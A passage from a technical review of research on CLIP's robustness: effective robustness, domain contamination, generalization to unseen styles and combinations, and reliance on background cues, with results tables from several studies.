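Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. The prediction comes from a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet, whose training data resembles the ImageNet test set. That test set differs somewhat from the web images used to train a CLIP model, so the model's ImageNet score may understate its general ability. If so, the line predicts too low a score on the shifted set, and the model appears robust.

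Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of standard test set can reverse a comparison of robustness. They made a second standard test set from YFCC by matching its captions to ImageNet class names. Among models with equal accuracy on ImageNet, those trained on YFCC mostly did better on ImageNet-V2 than those trained on ImageNet, but the order mostly reversed when the models were matched on the YFCC test set instead. The problem also affects ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which appeared robust on variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, when accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the baseline.

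Their solution predicts shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies, *x* and *y*:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

The line becomes a plane, fitted to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

| Training data of the CLIP models | One standard test set (ImageNet) | Two standard test sets |
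|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Among the models in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy. Adding accuracy on a LAION test set as a second predictor raised this to 98%. The plane fitted with both predictors also worked for larger, downloaded OpenCLIP models that were not used to fit it. When measured against the plane instead of ImageNet accuracy alone, their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 on LAION, but was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

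Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no general advantage in effective robustness. The models are still much more accurate on sketches and renditions than ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet score, but in their analysis, accuracy on images like those in training accounts for most of the difference. This agrees with Fang and colleagues on the importance of data, but casts doubt on the idea that CLIP is unusually good at handling unfamiliar images.

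Controlling for accuracy on the second test set may remove too much. If LAION contains drawings, its test set does too, so this also controls for skill with drawings. The method requires samples from each model's training data, so outsiders cannot apply it to OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted sets may not be new to a model trained on web data, a problem known as domain contamination.

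## Whether CLIP handles unseen styles and unseen combinations

CLIP models recognise many sketches, but this says little about how they handle unfamiliar styles unless we know which sketches they trained on. Take a test sketch of a dog. What a correct answer shows depends on the training images:

| Training images | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|
| The same sketch, or a slightly shifted or cropped copy | The model may have memorised the picture |
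| Other sketches of dogs | It can recognise a familiar class in a familiar style |
| Photographs of dogs, and sketches only of other things | It can combine a familiar class with a familiar style, which is compositional generalization |
| Photographs of dogs, and no sketches | It can recognise a familiar class in a new style, which is domain generalization |

A domain here is a group of images with a common style, such as photographs, sketches or paintings. Domain contamination occurs when the training set contains images in the test set's style. Sketches of cats in the training set contaminate a test on sketches of dogs, even if the training set has no sketches of dogs. Removing copies of the test images from the training set therefore does not remove domain contamination.

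### Removing the closest training images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first looked for near-duplicates of test images in the training data. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. Even 3.1% is too small a share to explain CLIP's accuracy of around 50% on ImageNet-Sketch.

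Training images can also be very similar to a test image without being copies. Similarity here means the cosine similarity of two images' CLIP embeddings, which reflects both content and style. A model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of test sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, compared with 69% of those whose closest image was nearly identical.

To find out how much CLIP depends on these close matches, the team removed them and retrained. They used ImageNet's training set as the standard, because ImageNet classifiers do poorly on sketches. For each test image *t*, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image *x* that was more similar to *t* than that:

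$$\text{remove } x \text{ if } \operatorname{sim}(x,t)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}\operatorname{sim}(z,t)\text{ for some test image } t$$

Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. The team would remove a LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.7 but keep one with a similarity of 0.5, unless it was too close to another test image. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images with captions such as "a photo of a dog". After pruning, the closest training image to each test image was therefore exactly as close as in ImageNet.

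The table gives zero-shot accuracy for ViT-B/32 models trained from scratch:

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

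Removing the training images most like ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. The pruned model still scored about 30 points higher than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, which would score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches between training and test images contribute to CLIP's accuracy but are not its main source.

The pruning rule removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled those in the test set. It left sketches of cats and chairs, and possibly sketches of dogs drawn in a different manner. The team said their method could not measure accuracy on a style absent from the training data, since that would require a reliable way to find every sketch in LAION. They also left open whether CLIP can learn to recognize sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

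### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in sketches, paintings and clip art. A third label, "ambiguous", covered mixtures, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, and images that were mainly text.

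The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained the classifiers on 13,000 of them. They then set the thresholds so that, on a validation set, 98% of the images accepted into each group belonged there. These thresholds miss more than half of the images of each kind, but LAION-200M is large enough to still leave 57 million images for LAION-Natural and 16 million for LAION-Rendition.

The test sets also needed cleaning. ImageNet-R is supposed to contain only renditions, but of 1,000 images the team labelled from it, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. A model could classify some of these correctly without being able to recognize drawings. The team applied the same strict classifiers to the test sets, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 16,000.

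The team then trained ViT-B/32 models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions:

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
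| Random subset of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained on LAION-Natural, which contains no renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random subset, but slightly more accurate on natural images. It scored 22.0% on the uncleaned rendition sets, so the stray photographs in them had probably raised its score.

Unlike LAION-Natural, the random subset contains many ambiguous images as well as renditions, so either could explain its higher accuracy. The mixed sets, which contain only images that the classifiers confidently labelled as natural or as renditions, restored all of the lost accuracy. Ambiguous images may still help, but they were not necessary to match the random subset's accuracy.

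The gap remained as training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images reached around 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random subsets of the same size. Their effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was also much lower, closer to that of ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, their effective robustness was about the same as that of models trained on ordinary LAION data.

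### Why the pruning result needs a new interpretation

By the classifiers' strict count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M before the earlier pruning. After pruning against all six test sets, they still made up at least 6.4%, or more than 11 million images. ImageNet's training set contains about 5,000 renditions by the same count.

The pruned data and ImageNet therefore matched in how close their nearest image was to each test image, but differed in how much a model could learn about drawings from them. The pruned model does lead an ImageNet classifier by 30 points, but that isn't evidence that CLIP can handle a style missing from its training data. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs to train on many drawings, but that these don't have to closely resemble the test images.

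This also adds detail to the finding by Fang and colleagues that the training distribution explains CLIP's robustness. For sketches and other renditions, robustness depends mostly on having renditions in the training data.

Photographs still help a model learn from drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions to sets of photographs, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. For a fixed total, the paper's text and one of its figure captions differ on whether photographs or renditions should be in the majority, but an equal mix is within the best range in both.

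The experiments did not control which objects appear in each set, so LAION-Rendition may happen to show more of the test classes than LAION-Natural does. In a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of image, 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural had another label. Any drawings left in LAION-Natural would have raised the 17.8%, so the figure for a model trained on no drawings could be lower.

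Filtering and retraining on this scale take a lot of compute. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) proposes using unlearning to make a trained CLIP model forget certain styles before testing it on them. This takes less compute than training from scratch, but it can be hard to verify that the model has lost everything it learned from a style.

### Controlling classes and styles separately

LAION-Natural excludes every kind of drawing at once, so it cannot show whether training on paintings and clip art helps a model recognize sketches, or whether training on sketches of cats helps it recognize sketches of dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested both by controlling which classes appeared in which styles.

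They used DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, sketches, clip art, paintings, infographics and quickdraw (simple line doodles). They held out 15 classes, including lion, penguin and pizza, and tested models on these classes in one style at a time. Dogs were not among the 15, so lions take their place in this experiment. The models chose among all 345 class names.

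Every training set contained photographs of all the classes, together with the captioned photographs of ImageNet-Captions. For a test on sketches of lions, the four mixtures were:

- **Photographs only.**
- **Other styles.** Clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles of every class, including lions, but no sketches.
- **Some sketches.** Sketches of the 330 other classes, but no further styles.
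- **Other styles and some sketches.** Both of these additions.

The sets were of comparable size, so adding a style meant including fewer images of other kinds. As an upper bound, Kempf and colleagues also trained models on sketches of the held-out classes themselves. The table gives accuracy on the held-out classes for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, averaged over three runs. Each column repeats the design with a different test style:

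| Training mixture | Sketches | Clip art | Paintings | Infographics | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Other styles | 30.1% | 27.4% | 33.8% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Some classes in the test style | 19.2% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Other styles and some classes in the test style | 28.1% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus the held-out classes in the test style | 44.3% | 36.6% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 51.5% |

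Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the training set contained no sketches from DomainNet. The other styles did not help with paintings, perhaps because paintings often contain as much detail as photographs.

Adding a style helps more when it resembles the test style. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one by one, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly reduced it. Sketches were the most useful addition for clip art. Training data that lacks a style can therefore still contain others that closely resemble it.

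Even the best of these mixtures stayed well below the upper bound. Kempf and colleagues also added pictures of the held-out classes in the test style, a few at a time. In every style except quickdraw, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures added and reached its maximum only once they had added them all.

Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also improved with more varied styles, from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches, so this pattern does not depend on captions. CLIP usually did better, especially when the training set contained some classes in the test style. On clip art and quickdraw, however, the classifier trained on other styles scored higher than CLIP.

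### How sketches of some classes can hurt the others

Kempf and colleagues found no sign that adding sketches of 330 classes to the other styles helped a model recognise sketches of the remaining 15, though one would expect it to. Accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%, and the direction of the change varied when they changed the image encoder or used SigLIP's loss.

They suspected that the model learns, as a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. Suppose a training set has 400 photographs of cats, 400 photographs of dogs and 200 sketches of cats. Overall, 60% of captions name a cat and 40% name a dog, but every sketch's caption names a cat. The loss therefore falls when the model treats the sketch style as evidence for "cat" and against "dog". When the model later receives a sketch of a dog, the style counts towards the wrong answer.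 If the training set had no sketches, nothing in it would link the style to either animal.

If the 200 sketches show teapots instead, the style becomes evidence for "teapot". That does no harm when the only options are "cat" and "dog", and the model still learns how line drawings represent shapes. Kempf and colleagues ran a large version of this test. They replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes do not appear in DomainNet, and so were never among the possible answers:

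| Training mixture | Sketches of classes among the answers | Sketches of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and some sketches | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| Other styles and some sketches | 28.1% | 36.9% |

With the replacement sketches, the model that also trained on other styles reached 36.9% on held-out classes. Sketches of other things can therefore help a model recognise a sketch of a lion, as long as they do not bias it toward competing answers. An ordinary classifier improved by a similar amount, from 22.2% to 30.1%, so the shortcut is not specific to CLIP's loss.

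The replacement also changed the source of the sketches and the number of classes they covered, which might explain some of the gain. To test the effect of the competing answers more directly, Kempf and colleagues trained on both kinds of sketch and gradually removed the classes that were among the possible answers. Accuracy rose at each step, with two exceptions.

In practice, people choose the classes for zero-shot classification long after training, so nobody can remove the competing classes in advance. Web data may also weaken the shortcut by including sketches of many classes. CC12M already contains many sketches and clip art images. When it was the base dataset, adding DomainNet sketches of some classes to the images in the other styles raised accuracy on the held-out classes from 51.2% to 51.7%.

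### Shared features and the quickdraw failure

If a model recognises lions in a new style by reusing what it learned from photographs, its embeddings of lions in different styles should have features in common. To test this, Kempf and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings and compared the strongest features for each class across pairs of styles. The model trained on other styles shared more of these features across styles than a model trained only on photographs, by 4.1 percentage points for sketches and 7.1 for clip art.

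These increases are modest. They come from the models based on CC12M, because the autoencoders found poor features in the models based on ImageNet-Captions. CC12M already contains drawings, so even its "photographs only" model had learned something about them, which may have reduced the difference.

On Quickdraw, similar embeddings were not enough for CLIP to recognise doodles of held-out classes. A model trained on other styles and on doodles of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the held-out classes. The held-out doodles were recognisable, since accuracy on them reached 51.5% when doodles of those classes were included in training. The bias towards classes seen as doodles probably contributed to the failure but can't fully explain it, because the model trained without any doodles scored only 4.8%.

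Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were causing the problem. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", and the rest used neutral words such as "image". The model placed doodles in a separate region of the embedding space, which would help it match them to captions that mention doodles. When all the captions were neutral, the embeddings of doodles mixed with those of other styles, but accuracy fell slightly, to 46.2% for the classes in the training doodles and 0.7% for the held-out classes.

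The team then looked at the earlier layers of the model trained on neutral captions, comparing how each layer arranged the classes in one style with how it arranged them in another. They also identified a circuit for each class in each style, made up of the neurons that most affected the class's score and the strongest connections between them.

Doodles (the quickdraw style) differed from the other styles by every measure. The network arranged their classes less similarly, used fewer of the same neurons for them and had less similar circuits. On a scale from 0 to 1, circuit similarity averaged 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles.

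A network can align its embeddings of doodles and photographs without sharing much computation between them. For a doodle of a cat, it could use detectors that respond only to doodles and still produce an embedding close to that of a cat photograph. If training included no doodles of lions, the network would have no such detectors for them, and its detectors for photographs of lions wouldn't respond to a few drawn lines. The final embeddings of the training classes would still look well aligned, so they wouldn't reveal this problem.

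The circuit measurements fit this explanation but do not establish it. The difference in circuit similarity is fairly small, and Kempf and colleagues did not test whether forcing the network to share circuits improves accuracy. Doodles also look different from photographs, which would reduce the overlap between circuits even if the smaller overlap does not cause the failure.

### The geometry of perfect recombination

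In controlled experiments, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) also found that training on more combinations of concepts improved accuracy on unseen combinations, whereas adding data alone did not. Models trained on more varied combinations also came closer to an additive structure, in which an embedding is the sum of one vector per concept. The embedding of a dog sketch, for example, would be a vector for "dog" plus a vector for "sketch".

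The same researchers later asked whether a model could manage without this structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), they prove that under certain conditions it cannot. If an image combines *k* concepts with values $c_1,\dots,c_k$, its embedding must be

$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i}$$

where $u_{i,c_i}$ is the vector for the value of concept *i*. The change from one value to another must also be perpendicular to the corresponding change for every other concept:

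$$(u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})=0\qquad\text{for } i\neq j$$

Three invented arrangements of cats and dogs show why both conditions matter:

| Arrangement | Cat photo | Dog photo | Cat sketch | Dog sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive and perpendicular | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Not additive | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1) |
| Additive but slanted | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) |

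Suppose we train a linear classifier to tell dogs from cats using everything except dog sketches. Long training with the usual loss leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. In the first two arrangements, this is the vertical line halfway between 0 and 1. A dog sketch at (1, 1) falls on the dog side, but one at (0.2, 1) falls on the cat side.

In the slanted arrangement, the outcome depends on which combination is missing. If dog sketches are missing from training, the classifier still labels them correctly. If cat sketches are missing instead, the boundary is again the vertical line at 0.5. Cat sketches have a first coordinate of 0.6, so the classifier labels them as dogs. Drawing an animal moves its embedding partly in the direction that separates dogs from cats, which the perpendicularity condition rules out.

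The theorem assumes that each concept has only two values, that the encoder stays fixed, and that a linear classifier learns from its embeddings by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The classifier must get every combination right after training on any permitted training set. It must also assign the same probabilities whichever permitted set it learned from, which Uselis and colleagues call stability. The permitted sets contain either just over half of all combinations or one starting combination plus one variation of each concept. With ten concepts, these sets contain 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

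The proof relies heavily on stability, the condition that the probabilities never depend on which combinations were in training. Under this condition, every training example must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Changing an image's style therefore cannot move its embedding towards or away from the boundary between dogs and cats, and changing the animal must move the embedding by the same vector in every style.

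A classifier can be useful without meeting the theorem's assumptions. If it gets only 95% of unseen combinations right, or its confidence varies with its training set, the theorem does not apply to its embeddings. The theorem also assumes a fixed encoder with classifiers trained on many datasets, whereas CLIP trains its encoder on one dataset. Uselis and colleagues list the fixed encoder and the strict stability requirement as limitations. They also do not address which attribute belongs to which object, information that a plain sum of concept vectors would lose.

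To see how close released models come, they tested encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on images that systematically varied concepts such as an object's shape, colour and position. They estimated each concept's vector by averaging the embeddings of all images sharing it. They then rescaled the embeddings so that a few strong directions could not dominate, and calculated R-squared, the share of the variation in embeddings that the sums of these vectors explain.

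| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Encoder with random weights | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared of the additive formula | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 | 1 |
| Average cosine similarity between directions of different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |

Directions for different concepts are therefore nearly perpendicular, but the additive formula leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The R-squared ranges cover several datasets, and on each one every pretrained encoder scored above the random one, though sometimes only slightly. DINO learns from images alone and scored about as well as CLIP and SigLIP, so a model does not need captions to develop this structure.

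Encoders with a more additive structure also generalized better. Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on other combinations. Accuracy rose with R-squared across the encoders on all three datasets. Some other property of the better encoders might improve both measures, so the correlation does not show that making embeddings more additive would raise accuracy. The encoders' own training data, which the researchers did not control, may also have included combinations similar to those in the test.

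### Illusion or weak generalization

The results of two studies of CLIP's generalization conflict less than their wording suggests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-domain] generalization". Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP can generalize, but weakly.

The word "illusion" fits the common view that CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch show it can handle new styles, because a model trained on the same number of images without renditions loses more than half of its accuracy on these tests. The remaining 17.8% accuracy is still far above the 0.5% or less that random guessing would give. But ImageNet classifiers also recognise some drawings after training almost entirely on photographs, so this ability does not set CLIP apart.

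Kempf and colleagues provide the better evidence that some generalization is real. On sketches, training only on photographs gave 19.5% accuracy, against an upper bound of 44.3%. Adding other styles to the training set closed 43% of that gap, and also adding sketches of classes outside the list of answers brought this to 70%. However, the upper bound depends on the training mixture. It was 50.3% when no other styles took up space in the training set, and both shares would be smaller if measured against that figure.

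How impressive the 43% is depends on how much the unseen style differs from the styles in training. Clip art and sketches both represent objects with outlines and flat areas, so a model that learns from one is partly prepared for the other. Quickdraw, the style least like the others, showed almost no transfer. CLIP thus seems able to apply what it has learned to a similar style, but there is little evidence so far that it can do so with a very different one.

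The evidence of real generalization is stronger for unseen combinations, though success still depends on the training data. Wiedemer and colleagues support this with retrieval tests on objects never seen together in training. Qu and Xie found that CLIP was weaker on objects in unusual combinations, and this weakness was only slightly smaller in larger models. In the pruning experiment, CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when the closest matches were removed from its training data. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it did so by combining the remaining sketches with photographs of the same classes, but some less similar sketches of those classes may also have remained.

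Renditions in the training data don't explain CLIP's robustness to other kinds of shift. Models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as ordinary ones on photographs of objects in unusual poses and places. The web may contain many such photographs, but no comparable filter exists for removing them, because an unusual pose is much harder to define than a drawing.

The largest of these controlled training sets has 57 million images, while some released models were trained on billions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at that scale, because the relative loss of accuracy stayed nearly constant as the data grew 14-fold. A direct test would need a set of billions of images that contains no drawings, and filters as strict as theirs would keep only about a quarter of the images.

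## Whether CLIP relies on backgrounds and other misleading cues

A spurious cue is a feature that often appears with a class in training but does not define it, such as the snow around most polar bears. The caption "polar bear" is associated with snow as well as the animal, so CLIP can match a polar bear picture to its caption using an embedding that records only the snow, provided no other picture in the batch shows snow.

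Snow also helps when the animal is hard to identify. Suppose polar bears and brown bears are equally common, and that 90% of polar bears but only 10% of brown bears stand on snow, with the rest on grass. If an animal's shape makes a polar bear four times as likely as a brown bear, snow raises the odds of a polar bear to 36 to 1, but grass lowers them to 4 to 9, so the model predicts "brown bear". Combining shape and background this way lowers the training loss, but it causes errors on a test set with many polar bears on grass.

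An early test used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in natural photographs. They argue that the usual shifted test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers and may miss those of CLIP. For their own test, CounterAnimal, they chose animals among ImageNet's classes and downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each from the wildlife site iNaturalist. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand, then labelled the backgrounds with terms such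 as "water", "snow" and "tree".

They split the photographs by the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. For each animal, photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy formed the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest formed the hard group. They kept only animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. However, the prompt used ImageNet's name for the animal, "ice bear", which may itself favour icy scenes. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

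Wang and colleagues then tested other models, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as options:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
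| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L classifier | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first model has the largest drop partly because its own accuracy determined the groups. Even if backgrounds had no effect, its best group would score higher than its worst by chance. The other models did not affect how the groups were chosen, and all of them also did worse on the hard photographs.

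Larger CLIP models and models trained on strictly filtered data, such as DataComp-1B, had smaller drops. More data of the same kind helped little. The drop for ViT-B/16 was 20.9 points with LAION-400M and 20.0 with LAION-2B, which has over five times as many pairs.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP to these cues, the reverse of the usual result on sketches and renditions. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 were about equally accurate on the easy photographs, but the classifier scored 4.7 points higher on the hard ones. The choice of hard photographs favours this result, because they come from the groups that a CLIP model got wrong. Wang and colleagues chose them this way deliberately, to find cues that matter for CLIP. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, against ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers also had the advantage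 of training on labelled examples of these same animals.

### The theoretical argument

Wang and colleagues also argue that the contrastive loss gives no extra protection against spurious cues. Using Xue and colleagues' simplified model, they prove that CLIP fails when the background is a stronger feature than the animal.

In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background feature had a size of 1, and the contrastive model was wrong on 31% of images where the background did not fit the animal. Wang and colleagues' theorem gives an error of at least 50% on such images if the size is 1.5, and at least 69% if the size is 2 and backgrounds vary little. The example and the theorem are compatible because they assume backgrounds of different strength.

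The theorem doesn't give a classifier's error rate, so it cannot show that CLIP is no better than a classifier. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues made ColoredCOCO, a set of images showing nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of each class's images shared one background colour, and the test images paired classes and colours differently. CLIP fine-tuned with the contrastive loss did no better than an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, whether or not the captions named the colour. But the captions came from templates and did not describe how objects of the same class differ, and Xue and colleagues' theory predicts an advantage only when captions describe those differences.

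### How much of the gap comes from backgrounds

Animals on different backgrounds may also differ in pose, distance and lighting. For example, a flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, while one in water is probably standing.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the background from photographs to isolate its effect. They used a segmentation model to cut out each object, then placed each cut-out on plain grey and enlarged it. They used two methods to choose which cut-out showed the animal. One took the cut-out with the highest probability for the correct class, which requires knowing the answer. The other relied on how certain five CLIP models were, without using the label.

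With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between common and uncommon backgrounds fell from 15.0 points to 8.5 with the first method and 8.8 with the second, so more than half of it remained when no background was visible. Rubinstein and colleagues estimate that the hard photographs are about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the background. Some of the reduction may come from enlarging the animal.

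With AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the object's outline as an extra input, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on common backgrounds and from 62.0% to 69.2% on uncommon ones, so the gap barely changed, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is a weaker test because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels.

Removing the background helped much more on some tests with deliberately misleading backgrounds. On one such part of the ImageNet-D dataset, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 60.4% without using the label and to 68.0% with it. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 86.8% without the label and to 96.0% with it, so most of the larger gain came from using the label.

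*Concept Regions Matter* identifies which parts of each image produced the wrong answer. The method groups an image's patches into clusters with similar vectors, blocks attention to one cluster at a time, and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the most important clusters overlap mainly with the background. For the other errors, the method uses a language model to check whether the predicted and correct classes look alike.

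CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method attributed 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors to the background. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In about 60% of all errors, the model confused the animal with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

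This count probably understates the role of backgrounds, because a background can change the prediction between two closely scored labels without supplying most of the similarity. In the example of the bear on grass, the animal's shape matches both "polar bear" and "brown bear", and the grass raises the score for "brown bear" above the other. Most of the similarity to "brown bear" could still come from the animal, in which case the method would count the error as a confusion between similar species. Removing the background captures such cases, which may be why Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger effect of up to 6.5 points, though they also tested a different model.

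### Varying backgrounds, size and viewpoint separately

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a test set that changes one factor at a time. It starts from 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, which gave 33,000 images. Each of these has 11 further versions with a different size, viewpoint, position or orientation, or with a tighter crop, for a total of 396,000 images.

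Changing only the background lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for three classes to more than 50 points for three others. Some of the loss may come from the editing model, which can distort an object while changing its surroundings.

The table gives accuracy for five of the 18 models tested. The figure in brackets is the share of errors that the method attributes to the background:

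| Model | New background | New background and viewpoint | New background and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% (15.6%) | 26.1% (16.8%) | 25.0% (33.9%) |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | 59.7% (16.9%) | 32.2% (17.1%) | 30.1% (35.5%) |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% (17.8%) | 34.2% (19.6%) | 33.5% (32.7%) |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8% (36.0%) | 26.0% (34.7%) | 25.6% (45.7%) |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% (15.9%) | 36.7% (16.8%) | 39.3% (30.4%) |

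Changing the viewpoint or the object's size roughly halves accuracy, but for most models only the change in size greatly raises the share of errors caused by the background. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the background causes errors on about 7% of the images with new backgrounds and 25% of those that also change the object's size. A smaller object gives the model less to recognise and leaves more room for the background.

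Among these LAION-2B models, larger models did not make fewer background-driven errors. When only the background was changed, such errors affected about 6.8% of images for both ViT-L/14 and the much larger ViT-bigG/14. On CounterAnimal, ViT-bigG/14's accuracy dropped by 5.4 points less than ViT-L/14's, but this may be because it is better at telling similar species apart rather than at ignoring backgrounds.

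Backgrounds do mislead CLIP, as Wang and colleagues claimed, and the effect can be large when the object is small or the scene is very unusual. But most of the CounterAnimal gap seems to have other causes, so its size does not measure how much a model relies on backgrounds. The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is uncertain because neither reply tested these classifiers on CounterAnimal with the backgrounds removed.

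### Tracing wrong answers to single components

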